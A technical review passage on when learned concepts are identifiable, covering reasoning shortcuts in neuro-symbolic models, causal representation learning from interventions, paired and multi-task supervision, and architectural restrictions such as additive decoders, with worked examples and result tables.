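A different layer might output the label of the most probable combination, which violates extremality. An extractor could then assign the true combination a probability of only 60% and still predict every label with certainty. Its concept probabilities would be wrong even if the task had no definite shortcuts.

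The theorem's condition on the count is the hardest to meet. With two yes-or-no concepts and an unrestricted extractor, the label 2c₁ + c₂ leaves no shortcuts, because it takes a different value for each of the four combinations. By contrast, BDD-OIA, a collection of real dashcam images, has 21 yes-or-no concepts and four yes-or-no actions as labels. That makes over two million combinations of concepts, though the driving rules exclude some, and at most 16 combinations of actions.

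Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 by comparing errors on labels with errors on concepts. They define a rule's knowledge complexity as the average number of concept combinations that a training label rules out, according to the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues. In the driving task with three concepts, "go" rules out seven of the eight combinations and "stop" rules out one. If half the scenes are labelled "go", the knowledge complexity is 4. It would reach its maximum of 7 if every label ruled out all but one combination.

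Yang and colleagues proved that if the complexity is below its maximum and the extractor is unrestricted, the label error can be zero while the concept error is arbitrarily large. They measure concept error as the negative logarithm of the probability the extractor gives the true combination. In a "stop" scene, the extractor can move nearly all its probability to another "stop" combination without affecting the label. The concept error is then 4.6 if 1% remains on the true combination and 13.8 if one millionth remains. It has no upper limit because the scale is logarithmic, even though the share of concepts a model gets wrong can't exceed 100%.

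Restricting the extractor can make accurate labels imply accurate concepts. According to the overview, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied a single network that reads k separate inputs, such as the two digits in a sum. They require that k copies of one concept value never give the same label as k copies of another. When label error is small, concept error is then at most proportional to the kth root of label error. For two digits, reducing label error by a factor of 100 lowers this bound only by a factor of 10. If the condition fails, as it does for two-bit parity, the labels can all be right while every concept is wrong.

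### Measured labels and measured concepts

The counts show which shortcuts are possible, but not which ones training will find. To see which ones it finds, researchers have trained models on labels alone and compared the models' concepts with human annotations. They score the predicted labels and concepts with F1, which combines precision and recall and is 100% for perfect predictions. Every model in the table was given the correct rule but no concept labels. The first three rows and the BDD-OIA row come from the 2023 study by Marconato and colleagues. The parity row comes from Bortolotti and colleagues (2025), and the last row comes from the 2024 rsbench study by Bortolotti and colleagues.

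| Task | Method | F1 on labels | F1 on concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums with gaps in training | DeepProbLog | 85% | 0.1% |
| Digit sums with gaps in training | Semantic Loss | 99% | 0.2% |
| Digit sums with gaps in training | Logic Tensor Networks | 98% | 0.3% |
| Parity of a digit sum | DeepProbLog | 99% | 43% |
| Real driving scenes (BDD-OIA) | DeepProbLog | 71% | 39% |
| Synthetic driving scenes (SDD-OIA) | DeepProbLog | 80% | 49% |

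For the digit sums with gaps, training contained 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. A model can therefore misread even digits as odd ones and still get the sums right. For example, 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 are both 12. These models read each image separately, but that doesn't prevent shortcuts when training leaves out too many pairs. Their concept scores are far below the roughly 10% that random guessing would give, which suggests that they misread digits systematically rather than at random. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) raised DeepProbLog's concept score on this task from 4% to 96% with a method that uses one labelled example per concept.

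The evidence from BDD-OIA is harder to interpret. An extractor trained directly on the annotations scored only 60% on concepts, so some of DeepProbLog's errors must reflect difficult images or poor annotations. DeepProbLog also scored 71% on labels, far from the perfect fit that the definition of a shortcut assumes. The pattern of its errors is more informative. For certain actions, it gave every training scene the same combination of concepts. Merging of this kind makes up most of the count in the driving example.

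### When the model also learns the rule

Many models with an explicit concept layer have to learn both the concepts and the rule. A concept bottleneck model, for instance, predicts the label from its concepts with a trainable layer, usually a linear one. The concepts in such models have no names in advance, so Bortolotti and colleagues accept any reordering of the concepts and any reversible relabelling of each one's values, provided the learned rule undoes the change. They call every other perfect fit a joint reasoning shortcut. The concepts, the rule, or both can be wrong.

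When the model learns the rule for the parity of two bits, 168 pairs of a remapping and a rule give the right label for every combination. Eight of these are acceptable, because there are two ways to order the bits and four ways to flip them, and each choice requires one particular rule. Flipping both bits, which was a shortcut under the given rule, is now acceptable. The other 160 pairs are joint shortcuts, compared with 15 shortcuts when the rule was given. On a parity task with only the first few digits, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts with a given rule and about 100,000 joint ones. Their theorem about a count of zero also holds when the model learns the rule.

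In one experiment, a bottleneck model learned to predict whether the sum of two digits was odd. Training left out every pair with an even digit first and an odd digit second. The remaining pairs can be fitted by a shortcut in which the extractor records only whether each digit is odd (1) or even (0), and the rule subtracts the second number from the first. This gives the correct 0 or 1 for every training pair, but −1 for the missing ones. The trained model scored 99% on familiar kinds of pairs and 1% on the missing kind. Adding labels for every concept raised the score on the missing kind to only 40%, because the model could still learn the wrong rule.

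When training included all kinds of pairs, two methods that learned their own rules used only about two of the ten digit values, as we would expect if they recorded only whether each digit was odd or even. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute such merging of digits to simplicity bias, training's tendency to favour simpler functions. By contrast, on ordinary digit addition, which has no joint shortcuts, most of the methods learned both good concepts and good rules.

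### The same concepts under a new rule

A shortcut does no harm as long as the model is used only for its original task, but it can become dangerous when the rule changes, as in the ambulance example. Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) tested this on computer-generated traffic scenes. They trained five types of model under the normal rules and evaluated them under rules that let the vehicle cross red lights in an emergency.

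| Model | F1 on concepts | F1 on labels, normal rules | F1 on labels, emergency rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 49% | 80% | 62% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 46% | 82% | 72% |
| Concept bottleneck with some concept labels | 61% | 60% | 45% |
| Ordinary neural network | 44% | 93% | 47% |
| Network using CLIP features | 43% | 90% | 81% |

Every model got worse under the new rules. DeepProbLog applies the rules it is given exactly, so its additional errors must come from its concepts. Some of those concepts may be shortcuts that the new rules expose, but ordinary perception errors can also matter more under one set of rules than another, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

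Concept scores do not predict the size of the drop. The network that used features from CLIP, a family of vision models trained with captions, lost only 9 points although its concepts scored lowest. The researchers extracted concepts from this network and the ordinary one after training, which adds noise, so the scores may understate what both networks represent. The ordinary network lost the most, but it has no explicit rule that an engineer could replace, so its drop may only reflect that it had learned the old rules.

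### Networks without a given rule

An ordinary neural network has no layer whose values must be concepts, so Bortolotti and colleagues consider reasoning shortcuts ill-defined for purely neural models, though they note that one image filter could respond to both pedestrians and red lights without distinguishing them. We can still divide such a network at any layer and treat the earlier part as the extractor and the later part as a learned rule. The network then resembles the joint setting, which usually allows more shortcuts.

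The resemblance is limited, because a neuro-symbolic model computes the label only from a short list of discrete concepts. An ordinary layer has hundreds or thousands of continuous values, and some can carry information that the label does not need. The classifiers that Reizinger and colleagues studied kept an object's position although the labels depended only on its shape. A network could therefore merge pedestrians and red lights in the part that determines "stop" and still distinguish them elsewhere. The count shows that a model can give correct labels without correct concepts, even when it has the true rule and has seen every combination, but not how likely a given network is to lack those concepts.

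Large pretrained models also differ in that they learn from many tasks at once. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues expect this to rule out some shortcuts. Matching huge numbers of images to captions, for example, probably requires a model to separate colour from shape. But they cite studies in which such models fail to identify basic visual concepts.

Language models can also reach correct answers by unintended routes. Suppose a question asks for the birthplace of the man who wrote *The Lord of the Rings*, and adds that the city is in the Orange Free State. A model should identify Tolkien and then find that he was born in Bloemfontein, but it could instead pick Bloemfontein because the question mentions the Orange Free State. Jiang and Bansal found in 2019 that models trained on such questions often matched keywords in this way. Here the model may represent each concept correctly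 but combine them by the wrong rule, which is closer to a joint shortcut. Marconato and colleagues regard making this connection precise as an open problem, because the existing theory requires a model with separate concepts and rules.

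## Which extra data or labels remove the ambiguity?

A reasoning shortcut survives training because it produces the same labels as the intended concepts. To remove it, trainers need further information that distinguishes the two. Each source of information rules out some shortcuts, and a combination of sources leaves only the shortcuts that none of them rules out.

In the driving example with two concepts, stop-or-go labels allow 27 remappings of the concepts, including the intended one. Suppose annotators also mark whether each scene contains a pedestrian. A "stop" scene without a pedestrian can then only mean a red light alone. But the two combinations with a pedestrian both mean "stop", and the extractor can still map each of them to either one, so 2² = 4 remappings remain. The network must now identify pedestrians correctly, but it can still be wrong about the red light whenever a pedestrian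 is present.

### Concept labels, further tasks and reconstruction

The table extends this count to the version with a green light and to reconstruction, another remedy, in which a decoder must redraw each image from its concepts. As before, the model has the correct rule, the extractor is unrestricted, and training covers every combination.

| Information used in training | Remappings that fit, two concepts | Remappings that fit, three concepts |
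|---|---|---|
| Stop-or-go labels | 27 | 823,543 |
| Stop-or-go labels and reconstruction | 6 | 5,040 |
| Stop-or-go labels and pedestrian labels | 4 | 6,912 |
| Stop-or-go labels, pedestrian labels and reconstruction | 2 | 144 |
| Labels for every concept | 1 | 1 |

Requiring a decoder to reconstruct the image from the concepts rules out merging. If the extractor gives two different combinations the same concepts, the decoder receives the same input for both and can't redraw both. Reconstruction needs no annotators, but it doesn't rule out reversible changes, such as swapping "pedestrian" and "red light". Real images also show the weather and the buildings, so the decoder needs extra variables for these. If the extra variables can also carry information about pedestrians, the concepts can merge again without harming the reconstruction.

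A second task can substitute for an annotator. If engineers also train the same extractor on the ambulance's rule, which requires a stop only for a pedestrian, the ambulance's labels are equivalent to pedestrian labels and reduce the 27 remappings to 4. Three of these are shortcuts, and removing them would require a further task that depends on the red light in scenes with a pedestrian. A task such as switching off the engine at every stop would add nothing, however many examples it had, because it groups the combinations exactly as the first task does.

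Concept labels are the most direct remedy, and the only one here that also establishes which name belongs to each concept. The number of labels needed depends on how many values or combinations the network has to tell apart. A network that reads digits one at a time has only ten values to learn, and the method in *Right for the Right Reasons* needed one labelled example per concept. By contrast, an unrestricted extractor for the 21 concepts in BDD-OIA could confuse a vast number of combinations. Concept labels also do not correct a learned rule, as the bottleneck model trained on odd and even sums showed.

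### What the data hold fixed

Counting works for a few yes-or-no concepts and a known rule. For continuous factors, *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general account that covers 31 earlier identifiability results as special cases. It starts from sets of data in which some property of certain factors stays the same, and calls this property an invariance. The property may be the factors' exact values, as in two photographs of the same pedestrian. It may also be their distribution, as in footage from two cities with the same traffic, or their relation to a task's label. The analyst must know which data share an invariance, and usually how many factors it covers, but doesn't need to know which factors they are.

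The theorem requires that some coordinates of the learned representation obey the invariance and keep all the information about the factors that the invariance covers. The invariance must also fail if those coordinates depend on any other factor. The coordinates are then an invertible function of only the covered factors. An invariance that covers pedestrians and red lights together therefore keeps the weather out, but the coordinates can still mix the two concepts. If a second invariance covers pedestrians and the weather, a coordinate that obeys both can depend only on pedestrians.

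Factors that no invariance covers generally stay unidentified. The exception is when a group of them is independent of the identified factors and the representation keeps all the information in the input. The data then identify that group as a whole.

Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) state the overlap more formally in *Concept Modulation Models*. If two models produce the same observations in every environment, some map turns the concepts of one into those of the other. The assumptions must allow both the mixing function that this map implies and the concept distributions it implies for the environments. The remaining ambiguity consists of the maps that meet both conditions.

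The second test uses the log ratio between the concepts' densities in two environments, which the proof for time-contrastive learning also uses. The number of environments needed depends on the model. In the paper's running example, the density of the k concepts c in environment a is a common density multiplied by exp(f(a)·c), up to a normalising constant. Subtracting the log density in a reference environment from the log densities in the others leaves equations that are linear in c. If the vectors f(a) vary in k independent directions, k + 1 environments are enough to fix the concepts up to an invertible linear map and a shift. Two models that agree in all the observed environments may still disagree in a new one. Yi and colleagues prove that they agree in the new environment exactly when the same equations between log ratios also hold there.

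### Changing one factor at a time

Auxiliary-variable theorems assume that the factors are independent within each segment or class, but real factors often influence one another, as when rain keeps pedestrians at home. Causal representation learning tries to recover such factors and the graph of which ones influence which. It relies mainly on interventions, which change how one factor arises and leave the rest of the process unchanged.

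If rain influences the number of pedestrians, the joint density of the two factors is

p(rain) · p(pedestrians | rain)

An intervention on rain replaces only the first term. When we divide the density of the observations after the intervention by the density before it, the second term and the term for the mixing function cancel. The ratio depends only on rain, even though rain and pedestrians are correlated, because the second term contains their correlation.

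Pedestrians are harder to isolate. A perfect intervention cuts a factor off from its causes. For example, a film crew could send extras into the street by lottery, whatever the weather. This replaces p(pedestrians | rain) with a new density p̃(pedestrians), so the ratio of the new density to the original still depends on both rain and pedestrians. But if the crew runs a second lottery with different odds, the density ratio between the two staged data sets depends only on pedestrians.

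A numerical example shows what interventions can reveal. It comes from Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*. Let Z₂ be rainfall and Z₁ the number of pedestrians, both measured from their averages, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be independent noise with variance 1:

Z₂ = ε₂ and Z₁ = −Z₂ + ε₁

Two sensors record X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂ and X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂, where Z₁ is the number of pedestrians and Z₂ is rainfall. A rival account keeps rainfall but replaces Z₁ with Z₁′ = Z₁ + Z₂, the number of pedestrians adjusted for rain. Z₁′ and Z₂ are independent, and the sensors record X₁ = −2Z₁′ + 4Z₂ and X₂ = 2Z₁′ − 3Z₂. The first two rows of the table are in the paper, and the third applies the same equations to a perfect intervention on pedestrians.

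| Data | Variance of X₁ | Variance of X₂ | Covariance | Can the rival match it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 20 | 13 | −16 | Yes |
| Variance of rainfall reduced to 1/4 | 8 | 6.25 | −7 | Yes |
| Pedestrians independent of rain, with variance 1 | 8 | 5 | −6 | No |

The rival's factors are already independent, so an intervention can only change their variances. If Z₁′ has variance v and rainfall has variance w, the rival predicts variances of 4v + 16w and 4v + 9w, with a covariance of −4v − 12w. Matching the variances in the last row requires v = 2/7 and w = 3/7, which would make the covariance about −6.29 instead of −6.

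This works only if the intervention is perfect. If rain still kept people at home and the intervention only made the number of pedestrians more variable, the rival could fit the data with a larger variance for Z₁′.

### How many interventions are enough?

Squires and colleagues proved that one perfect intervention per factor is enough when both the mixing and the factors' influence on one another are linear. Fewer are not always enough, because two different models can fit equally well if even one factor has no intervention. Two later papers relax the linearity assumptions. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) assumes linear relations between the factors, with Gaussian noise, but allows any smooth one-to-one mixing. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*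 (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) assumes no particular form for the relations or the mixing.

| Result | Perfect interventions needed | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | One per factor | Order and scale |
| Buchholz and colleagues | One per factor | Order and scale |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, two factors | One per factor | Order and a separate distortion of each factor |
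| von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number of factors | Two different ones per factor | Order and a separate distortion of each factor |

The first three results also need data collected without any intervention. None of the four requires the analyst to know which factor an intervention changed, but the last requires knowing which two data sets come from interventions on the same factor, as an analyst would after running one experiment at two settings.

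The proof of the last result uses the ratio of the two staged data sets' probability densities. In the true model, this ratio is a function r(v) of the factor v that the interventions changed. In a rival model that fits all the data, it is a function of a single rival factor. The two functions must agree for every observation, so r(v) stays the same when any other rival factor changes. If the derivative of r is never zero, v must also stay the same, so it depends only on that single rival factor. For Gaussian interventions with equal variances, the derivative is never zero as long as the means differ.

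With only one intervention per factor, a rival model might fit the data by swapping the two targets, treating the intervention on rain as one on pedestrians. The two-factor theorem rules this out by assuming a genericity condition, which excludes mechanisms that happen to be tuned to each other. Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that mechanisms chosen at random should satisfy it.

Buchholz and colleagues' proof has two stages. The first determines the mixing up to a linear map. With Gaussian factors, the log odds that a sample came from an intervention rather than the original data are a quadratic function of the factors. The squared terms involve at most two directions, one for the target and one for its combination with its causes, and this structure rules out nonlinear ambiguity. The second stage uses the theorem of Squires and colleagues to resolve the remaining linear ambiguity.

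Weaker interventions recover much less. If they alter a factor's dependence on its causes without removing it, then even in the linear models they identify only which factors are ancestors of which, not the factors themselves. Buchholz and colleagues show that if interventions change only the noise in each factor, every causal graph fits the data. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants*, a 2024 extension of the linear theory, proves that covariances are no longer enough when there are more factors than observed variables, but that one perfect intervention per factor still suffices if the noise is non-Gaussian.

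Buchholz and colleagues tested their theorem by training a network to distinguish each intervention's data from the original data. With five factors and 20 observed variables, the average correlation between true and recovered factors was 0.97, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary VAE. On images of five balls whose coordinates influenced one another (ten factors), the correlation was 0.94, compared with 0.31 for the VAE. All these interventions also shifted the mean of the targeted factor. Without such shifts the factors are still identifiable, but training often failed to find them.

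Biology offers interventions of roughly the right kind. Squires and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently selective drug might disrupt a single mechanism in a cell. They applied their method to gene activity in 90,000 lung cancer cells with different mutations, then used the fitted model to generate artificial data with known factors. The method recovered that model, but they tested it with one million to 100 million samples, far more than the number of real cells.

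### Pairs that differ in a few factors

With interventions, the analyst compares whole data sets. Pairs of observations that show the same scene with a few factors changed are more informative. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that such pairs identify independent factors up to order and a separate distortion of each. The analyst needs to know how many factors changed, but not which ones.

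Suppose scenes have three factors (a pedestrian's position, the brightness of a traffic light and the weather) and the two images in each pair differ in exactly one factor. A correct representation has one coordinate per factor, so two of its coordinates stay fixed in every pair. If two coordinates each mixed position with brightness, a change in position alone would move both, leaving only one fixed.

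For each factor, there must also be two pairs that both hold that factor fixed and have no other fixed factor in common. In the example, one pair might hold position and brightness fixed while another holds position and weather fixed, which singles out position. If position and brightness always changed together, no comparison could separate them.

In practice the number of changed factors is unknown and varies from pair to pair, so Locatello and colleagues estimated it during training. Their encoder gives a probability distribution for each coordinate of each image, and the method treats a coordinate as unchanged if its distributions for the two images are close. The theorem does not cover this estimate, but in experiments with over 15,000 models on five data sets, including one of photographs of a real robot arm, the researchers could reliably obtain disentangled representations without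 using factor labels to choose among runs. In their 2018 study, which used single images, they had found no way to do so.

Such pairs can be easy to collect. Neighbouring frames of a video often differ in only a few respects, though a sudden change of lighting or a moving camera can alter many factors at once. Pairs can also be easier to collect than labels. For example, *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) notes that photographing different people in the same glasses is easier than defining labels for styles of glasses.

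### Many tasks that each use few factors

Unlike pairs and interventions, a large collection of tasks stays within outcome supervision, since each task supplies only final labels. If the tasks are diverse enough, the labels fix the representation up to an invertible linear map, as in Roeder and colleagues' theorem. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) shows how to remove the linear ambiguity as well. It assumes that each task depends on only a few factors, and it requires the network to solve each task with no more coordinates than the task has relevant factors.

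In the rotated driving network, c₁ = (p + r)/√2 and c₂ = (r − p)/√2. A task that depends only on pedestrians needs p = (c₁ − c₂)/√2, which uses both coordinates. If the network can use only one coordinate for this task and only one for a task about red lights, it has to represent p and r separately.

The theorem requires that, for every factor, the tasks that ignore it together use all the others. Each task can still use several factors. With three factors, tasks that use the first and second, the second and third, and the first and third meet this condition. If every driving task used both pedestrians and red lights, the condition would fail and the two could remain mixed. The theorem leaves only the factors' order and scale undetermined, even if the factors are correlated. However, it assumes that there are infinitely many tasks and that the labels depend on weighted sums of the factors,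 which excludes a rule such as "pedestrian or red light".

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the idea on images of 3D shapes, with tasks that each depended on a few of the factors. A penalty on the number of coordinates used recovered the factors well even when they were strongly correlated. Ahuja and colleagues' method did much worse on correlated factors because it relies on linear ICA, which assumes the factors are independent. Choosing the strength of the penalty is still an unsolved problem. Accuracy on new examples can't be used to choose it, because a representation that mixes the factors can predict the labels just as well.

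Fumero, Wenzel and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning*, added a penalty that encourages tasks to reuse the same coordinates, so the analyst doesn't need to know the number of factors. On artificial images, they trained identical networks with and without the two penalties. Accuracy was similar, but the networks without penalties were much less disentangled. Both sets of networks had the same labels, so the tasks alone were not enough to disentangle the factors. They also applied the method to real images and text, but they concede that the theorem's assumptions probably fail there and that a single set of true factors may not even exist.

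### Recovering only the concepts that someone wants

One intervention per factor is a lot to require if the world has thousands of factors. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) require less by not trying to recover most of the factors. They treat a concept as a direction a in some underlying representation z, so that a·z measures how strongly an input shows the concept. They also replace interventions with filtering. To study redness, for example, someone takes a general collection of images and keeps those that look about equally red.

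Filtering for a value b, with Gaussian noise of variance σ² in the judgement, multiplies the density of z by a bell curve in a·z. The log ratio of the filtered density to the original one is therefore

−(a·z − b)²/(2σ²) + constant

The original density cancels, however complicated it is, leaving only the chosen concept. A filter can also select for several concepts at once, as long as, for any two wanted concepts, some filter uses the first but not the second. Rajendran and colleagues proved that n concepts typically need n + 2 data sets, one of them unfiltered. The concepts are then identifiable up to order, scale and a shift. For five concepts in a representation with 1,000 dimensions, that means 7 data sets instead of roughly 1,000. Adapting the iVAE proof would also work, but would require 2n + 1 data sets and a stronger diversity condition.

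In simulations with two to four wanted concepts and up to eight underlying dimensions, the average correlation between the recovered and true concepts was between 0.86 and 0.98. The theorem does not cover the other dimensions, which no filter acts on.

### Can anyone intervene on honesty?

An engineer can change a traffic light or hire a crowd of extras, but there is no comparable way to change only a language model's honesty. A developer can instruct the model to lie, but the instruction may also change its tone, its confidence and the facts it mentions, and would not necessarily cut honesty off from its usual causes. The theorems about perfect interventions on single factors would then not apply. Their conditions can be hard to meet even in experimental science. Yao and colleagues cite an ecology experiment where researchers had several views of each scene and could perform some interventions,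 but neither the existing methods for multi-view data nor those for interventional data applied directly.

*Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) proves that causal factors can be identified even when interventions target several factors at once. The proof still assumes that the mixing is linear and that interventions override the usual causes of the factors they target.

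Yao and colleagues argue more generally that identifying a variable does not require a causal intervention. In a simulation, they found that methods designed for interventions worked as long as the right distributions stayed the same across data sets. Causal assumptions become necessary when the analyst also wants to know which variables influence which. On this view, a developer could compare texts that differ in little besides honesty, or filter answers by how honest they seem, instead of setting the model's honesty directly.

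Rajendran and colleagues tried something close to this with truthfulness in the language model LLaMA-7B. They took pairs of true and false answers to the same question and averaged the difference between their representations over many pairs. This should cancel whatever else varies and leave a direction for truth. Using an existing method to add this direction to the model's activations raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 25.7% to 28.8%. Adding a random direction gave 25.8%. Giving more weight to pairs that resembled the current question raised accuracy to 29.5%, but also altered the model's predictions more. They assumed that the model already represents truth as a direction, so the experiment tests whether the direction is useful, not whether the data identify it.

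These replies remove the need for a switch, but someone still has to know which answers differ in honesty. If human raters do the filtering, the data sets differ in how honest the answers seem to the raters. A model could then learn either "honest" or "convincing to raters", and adding more data sets filtered only by the raters' judgements would not separate the two. Separating them requires answers that fit one concept but not the other, such as convincing falsehoods about questions whose correct answers the developers have checked by other means.

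## How much can architecture and training bias settle?

Without the extra data or labels, the network's design may still rule out wrong concepts. A restriction makes some solutions impossible. For example, a network that has to read each bit of the XOR task separately cannot learn 14 of the 15 shortcuts. A preference leaves every solution possible but makes training more likely to find some than others. We can prove what a restriction excludes, but with a preference we can only predict which solution a training run will find.

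### Restrictions on the mixing function

The classic counterexamples work because the mixing function can be any smooth invertible function. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* narrows the choice by requiring each factor to move the observation in a direction perpendicular to all the others, which means the columns of the mixing function's matrix of derivatives must be orthogonal at every point. The motivation is that the factors' influences are not tuned to one another, and random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. For two random directions in an image with 12,288 colour values, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.01.

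This restriction excludes the Darmois construction whenever some of the recordings depend on each other. In that construction, the first recording depends only on the first supposed source, the second only on the first two, and so on, so the matrix of derivatives is triangular. An invertible triangular matrix with orthogonal columns must be diagonal. Each recording would then depend only on its own source, so the recordings would be independent, contradicting the assumed dependence.

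We can check this on the earlier example, where x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂. In terms of the Darmois sources, x₁ = √(2y₁) and x₂ = y₂√(2y₁). The two columns of derivatives have dot product y₂, which is not zero, so the restriction rules out this account. But it also rules out the true account, whose columns, (1, 0) and (1, 1), have dot product 1. The restriction helps only if the true mixing satisfies it, and the mixing of sounds at two microphones in a room may well not.

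*Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) studies how much freedom several such restrictions leave. The strictest allows only conformal maps, which preserve all angles. This restriction identifies the factors up to order, sign, shift and a common scale if at most one factor is Gaussian (for two factors, the proof instead assumes bounded ranges). With ten factors, preserving angles imposes 54 conditions on the derivatives at each point.

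Requiring a map to preserve volume imposes only one condition, and the twist satisfies it. Buchholz and colleagues prove that this requirement still allows a continuous family of wrong solutions. They compare volume-preserving maps to stirring an incompressible fluid, which moves the fluid around without changing its volume.

Mixing functions with orthogonal columns lie between these extremes. The paper proves that no gradual twist of the factors inside a disc can keep both the columns orthogonal and the observations unchanged. The proof covers only gradual changes, so isolated wrong solutions might still exist.

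| Restriction | Darmois construction | Rotating the factors after making them Gaussian | Gradual twist inside a disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal mixing | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Orthogonal columns | Excluded if the observed variables are dependent | Excluded if the true mixing is conformal | Excluded |
| Volume-preserving mixing | No general guarantee | No general guarantee | Allowed |

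Orthogonal columns alone are not enough if the observations look the same from every direction, as two independent Gaussian recordings do. Forré notes that orthogonality is not known to give full identifiability on its own. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* obtains it by adding conditions. The mixing must stay smooth and invertible up to the edges of the factors' ranges, which excludes the Gaussian case. Another condition limits how any two candidate mixing functions can differ when several factors change together. The factors must also either be independent, with at most one Gaussian, or be able to occur in every combination of values.

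### Images made of separate objects

A different restriction suits scenes with several objects. In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) require the decoder to draw each object separately and add the drawings together. They allow the factors to depend on each other.

Suppose an image of two balls is F₁(z₁) + F₂(z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are the balls' heights. A second additive decoder draws the same images from its own coordinates u₁ and u₂, so each height is a function of u₁ and u₂. Because the second decoder is additive, differentiating its image once with respect to u₁ and once with respect to u₂ gives zero. In terms of the true heights, that derivative is the sum, over both balls, of

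Fᵢ″(zᵢ) · (∂zᵢ/∂u₁)(∂zᵢ/∂u₂) + Fᵢ′(zᵢ) · ∂²zᵢ/∂u₁∂u₂

If the four images F₁′, F₁″, F₂′ and F₂″ are linearly independent, the sum can be zero only if every coefficient is zero. The product (∂zᵢ/∂u₁)(∂zᵢ/∂u₂) is therefore zero, so each height depends on only one learned coordinate near any given point. Further conditions, such as a connected range of training scenes, ensure that each coordinate corresponds to the same ball throughout that range.

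This argument excludes all three counterexamples in the table, because each mixes the heights in a way that makes the decoder non-additive. It fails for linear drawings because their second derivatives are zero. If an object has several factors, such as a ball that also moves sideways, those factors are identifiable only as a group.

Lachapelle and colleagues trained additive and ordinary decoders on images of two balls, leaving out all images with both balls in the upper half. Both decoders reproduced the training images well, but the additive one scored 91.5 out of 100 for recovering the balls' heights, compared with 70.6 for the ordinary one. It could also generate images with both balls in the upper half. However, an additive decoder cannot represent one ball hiding part of another.

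*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2026) treats additivity as one of several ways to define factors by how they act on the observation. None of these definitions requires the factors to be statistically independent. The strictest requires each factor to affect a set of pixels that no other factor affects, so a shadow or reflection that falls on another object violates it. A weaker definition allows two factors' sets to overlap, as long as neither contains the other. An object visible only through its reflection in another object would still violate this.

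Another definition that allows overlap requires the true factors to give the sparsest possible matrix of derivatives. If each object has a single factor, this can fail only when objects share more than half of the pixels they affect. Training can't enforce the condition directly, so Matthes and colleagues penalized overlap instead, which favors solutions that meet the condition but doesn't guarantee them. The penalty worked for small overlaps, but with larger ones more runs ended in poor solutions.

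All these results concern models that must reproduce the whole observation. A driving network that outputs only "stop" or "go" has no decoder to restrict, and it can discard any information it doesn't need to predict the label.

### When later layers preserve distances

The theorem of Nelson and colleagues restricts the trained network instead of the world, and applies to middle layers as well as to the last one. Split a network into an encoder f, which computes the representation, and later layers g, which turn it into the output. Assume that g is smooth and one-to-one, and that it stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The representations must also fill a convex region, one without dents or holes. If Δ is the largest distance between two representations, the proof has three steps:

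1. **Connect the two runs.** Suppose a second run has encoder f\* and later layers g\*, and that both runs give the same outputs. Then f\*(x) = T(f(x)), where T applies g and then the inverse of g\*.
2. **Limit the distortion.** Each of the two maps changes distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so T changes them by at most (1 + L)² = 1 + 2L + L². No distance changes by more than (2L + L²)Δ.
3. **Find the nearest rigid motion.** A theorem from geometry states that a map that nearly preserves all distances lies close to one that preserves them exactly, which can only be a combination of rotation, reflection and shift.

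Once aligned by the best rigid motion, the two representations therefore differ by at most c·√(2L + L²)·Δ, where c depends only on the number of dimensions.

Because of the square root, the bound is weak even for small distortions. In three dimensions, c is about 18.8, so the error is at most 0.27Δ if L is 0.0001, but the bound rises to 2.7Δ if L is 0.01. Since Δ is the distance between the two most different representations, the bound is informative only if it is below Δ. This requires L to be below about 0.0014, meaning the later layers change distances by less than 0.14%. Real networks may agree much better than this worst case.

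The theorem also does not cover the driving network under outcome supervision, because the network's later layers compress a two-dimensional representation into a single stop-or-go score and so can't be smooth and one-to-one. With many labels, the paper starts from the theorem that last layers agree up to a linear map. But that map may stretch some directions more than others, so the middle layers need not agree up to a rotation. To close this gap, we could treat the logits as the output and require the final weights to preserve distances too.

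### Removing the rotation

If two runs differ only by a rotation, linear ICA can find matching coordinates without labels. It searches for the directions along which the representations are least Gaussian. Rotating the representations rotates these directions with them, so both runs get the same coordinates, except for order and sign. Nelson and colleagues prove that a small initial error stays small if the best directions are clearly better than nearby ones.

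The conclusion that the coordinates match the world depends on assuming that the true factors are independent and non-Gaussian, that the model reconstructs its input perfectly, and that the true mapping from factors to inputs nearly preserves distances. The factors must also all have variance one, so a typical change in any factor must alter the image by about the same amount. A white square sliding across a black background satisfies the distance condition because each step changes the same number of pixels. Street scenes probably don't satisfy it, because a traffic light changing color alters far fewer pixels than a passing bus.

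One test of agreement between runs used pairs of autoencoders, networks that compress and rebuild their input, trained on handwritten digits from different initial weights. The test varied how strongly the decoder could distort distances. Pairs with less distortion agreed better, even when they did not rebuild the digits well. But at one extreme the networks were linear, and we would expect linear autoencoders to agree up to a rotation anyway.

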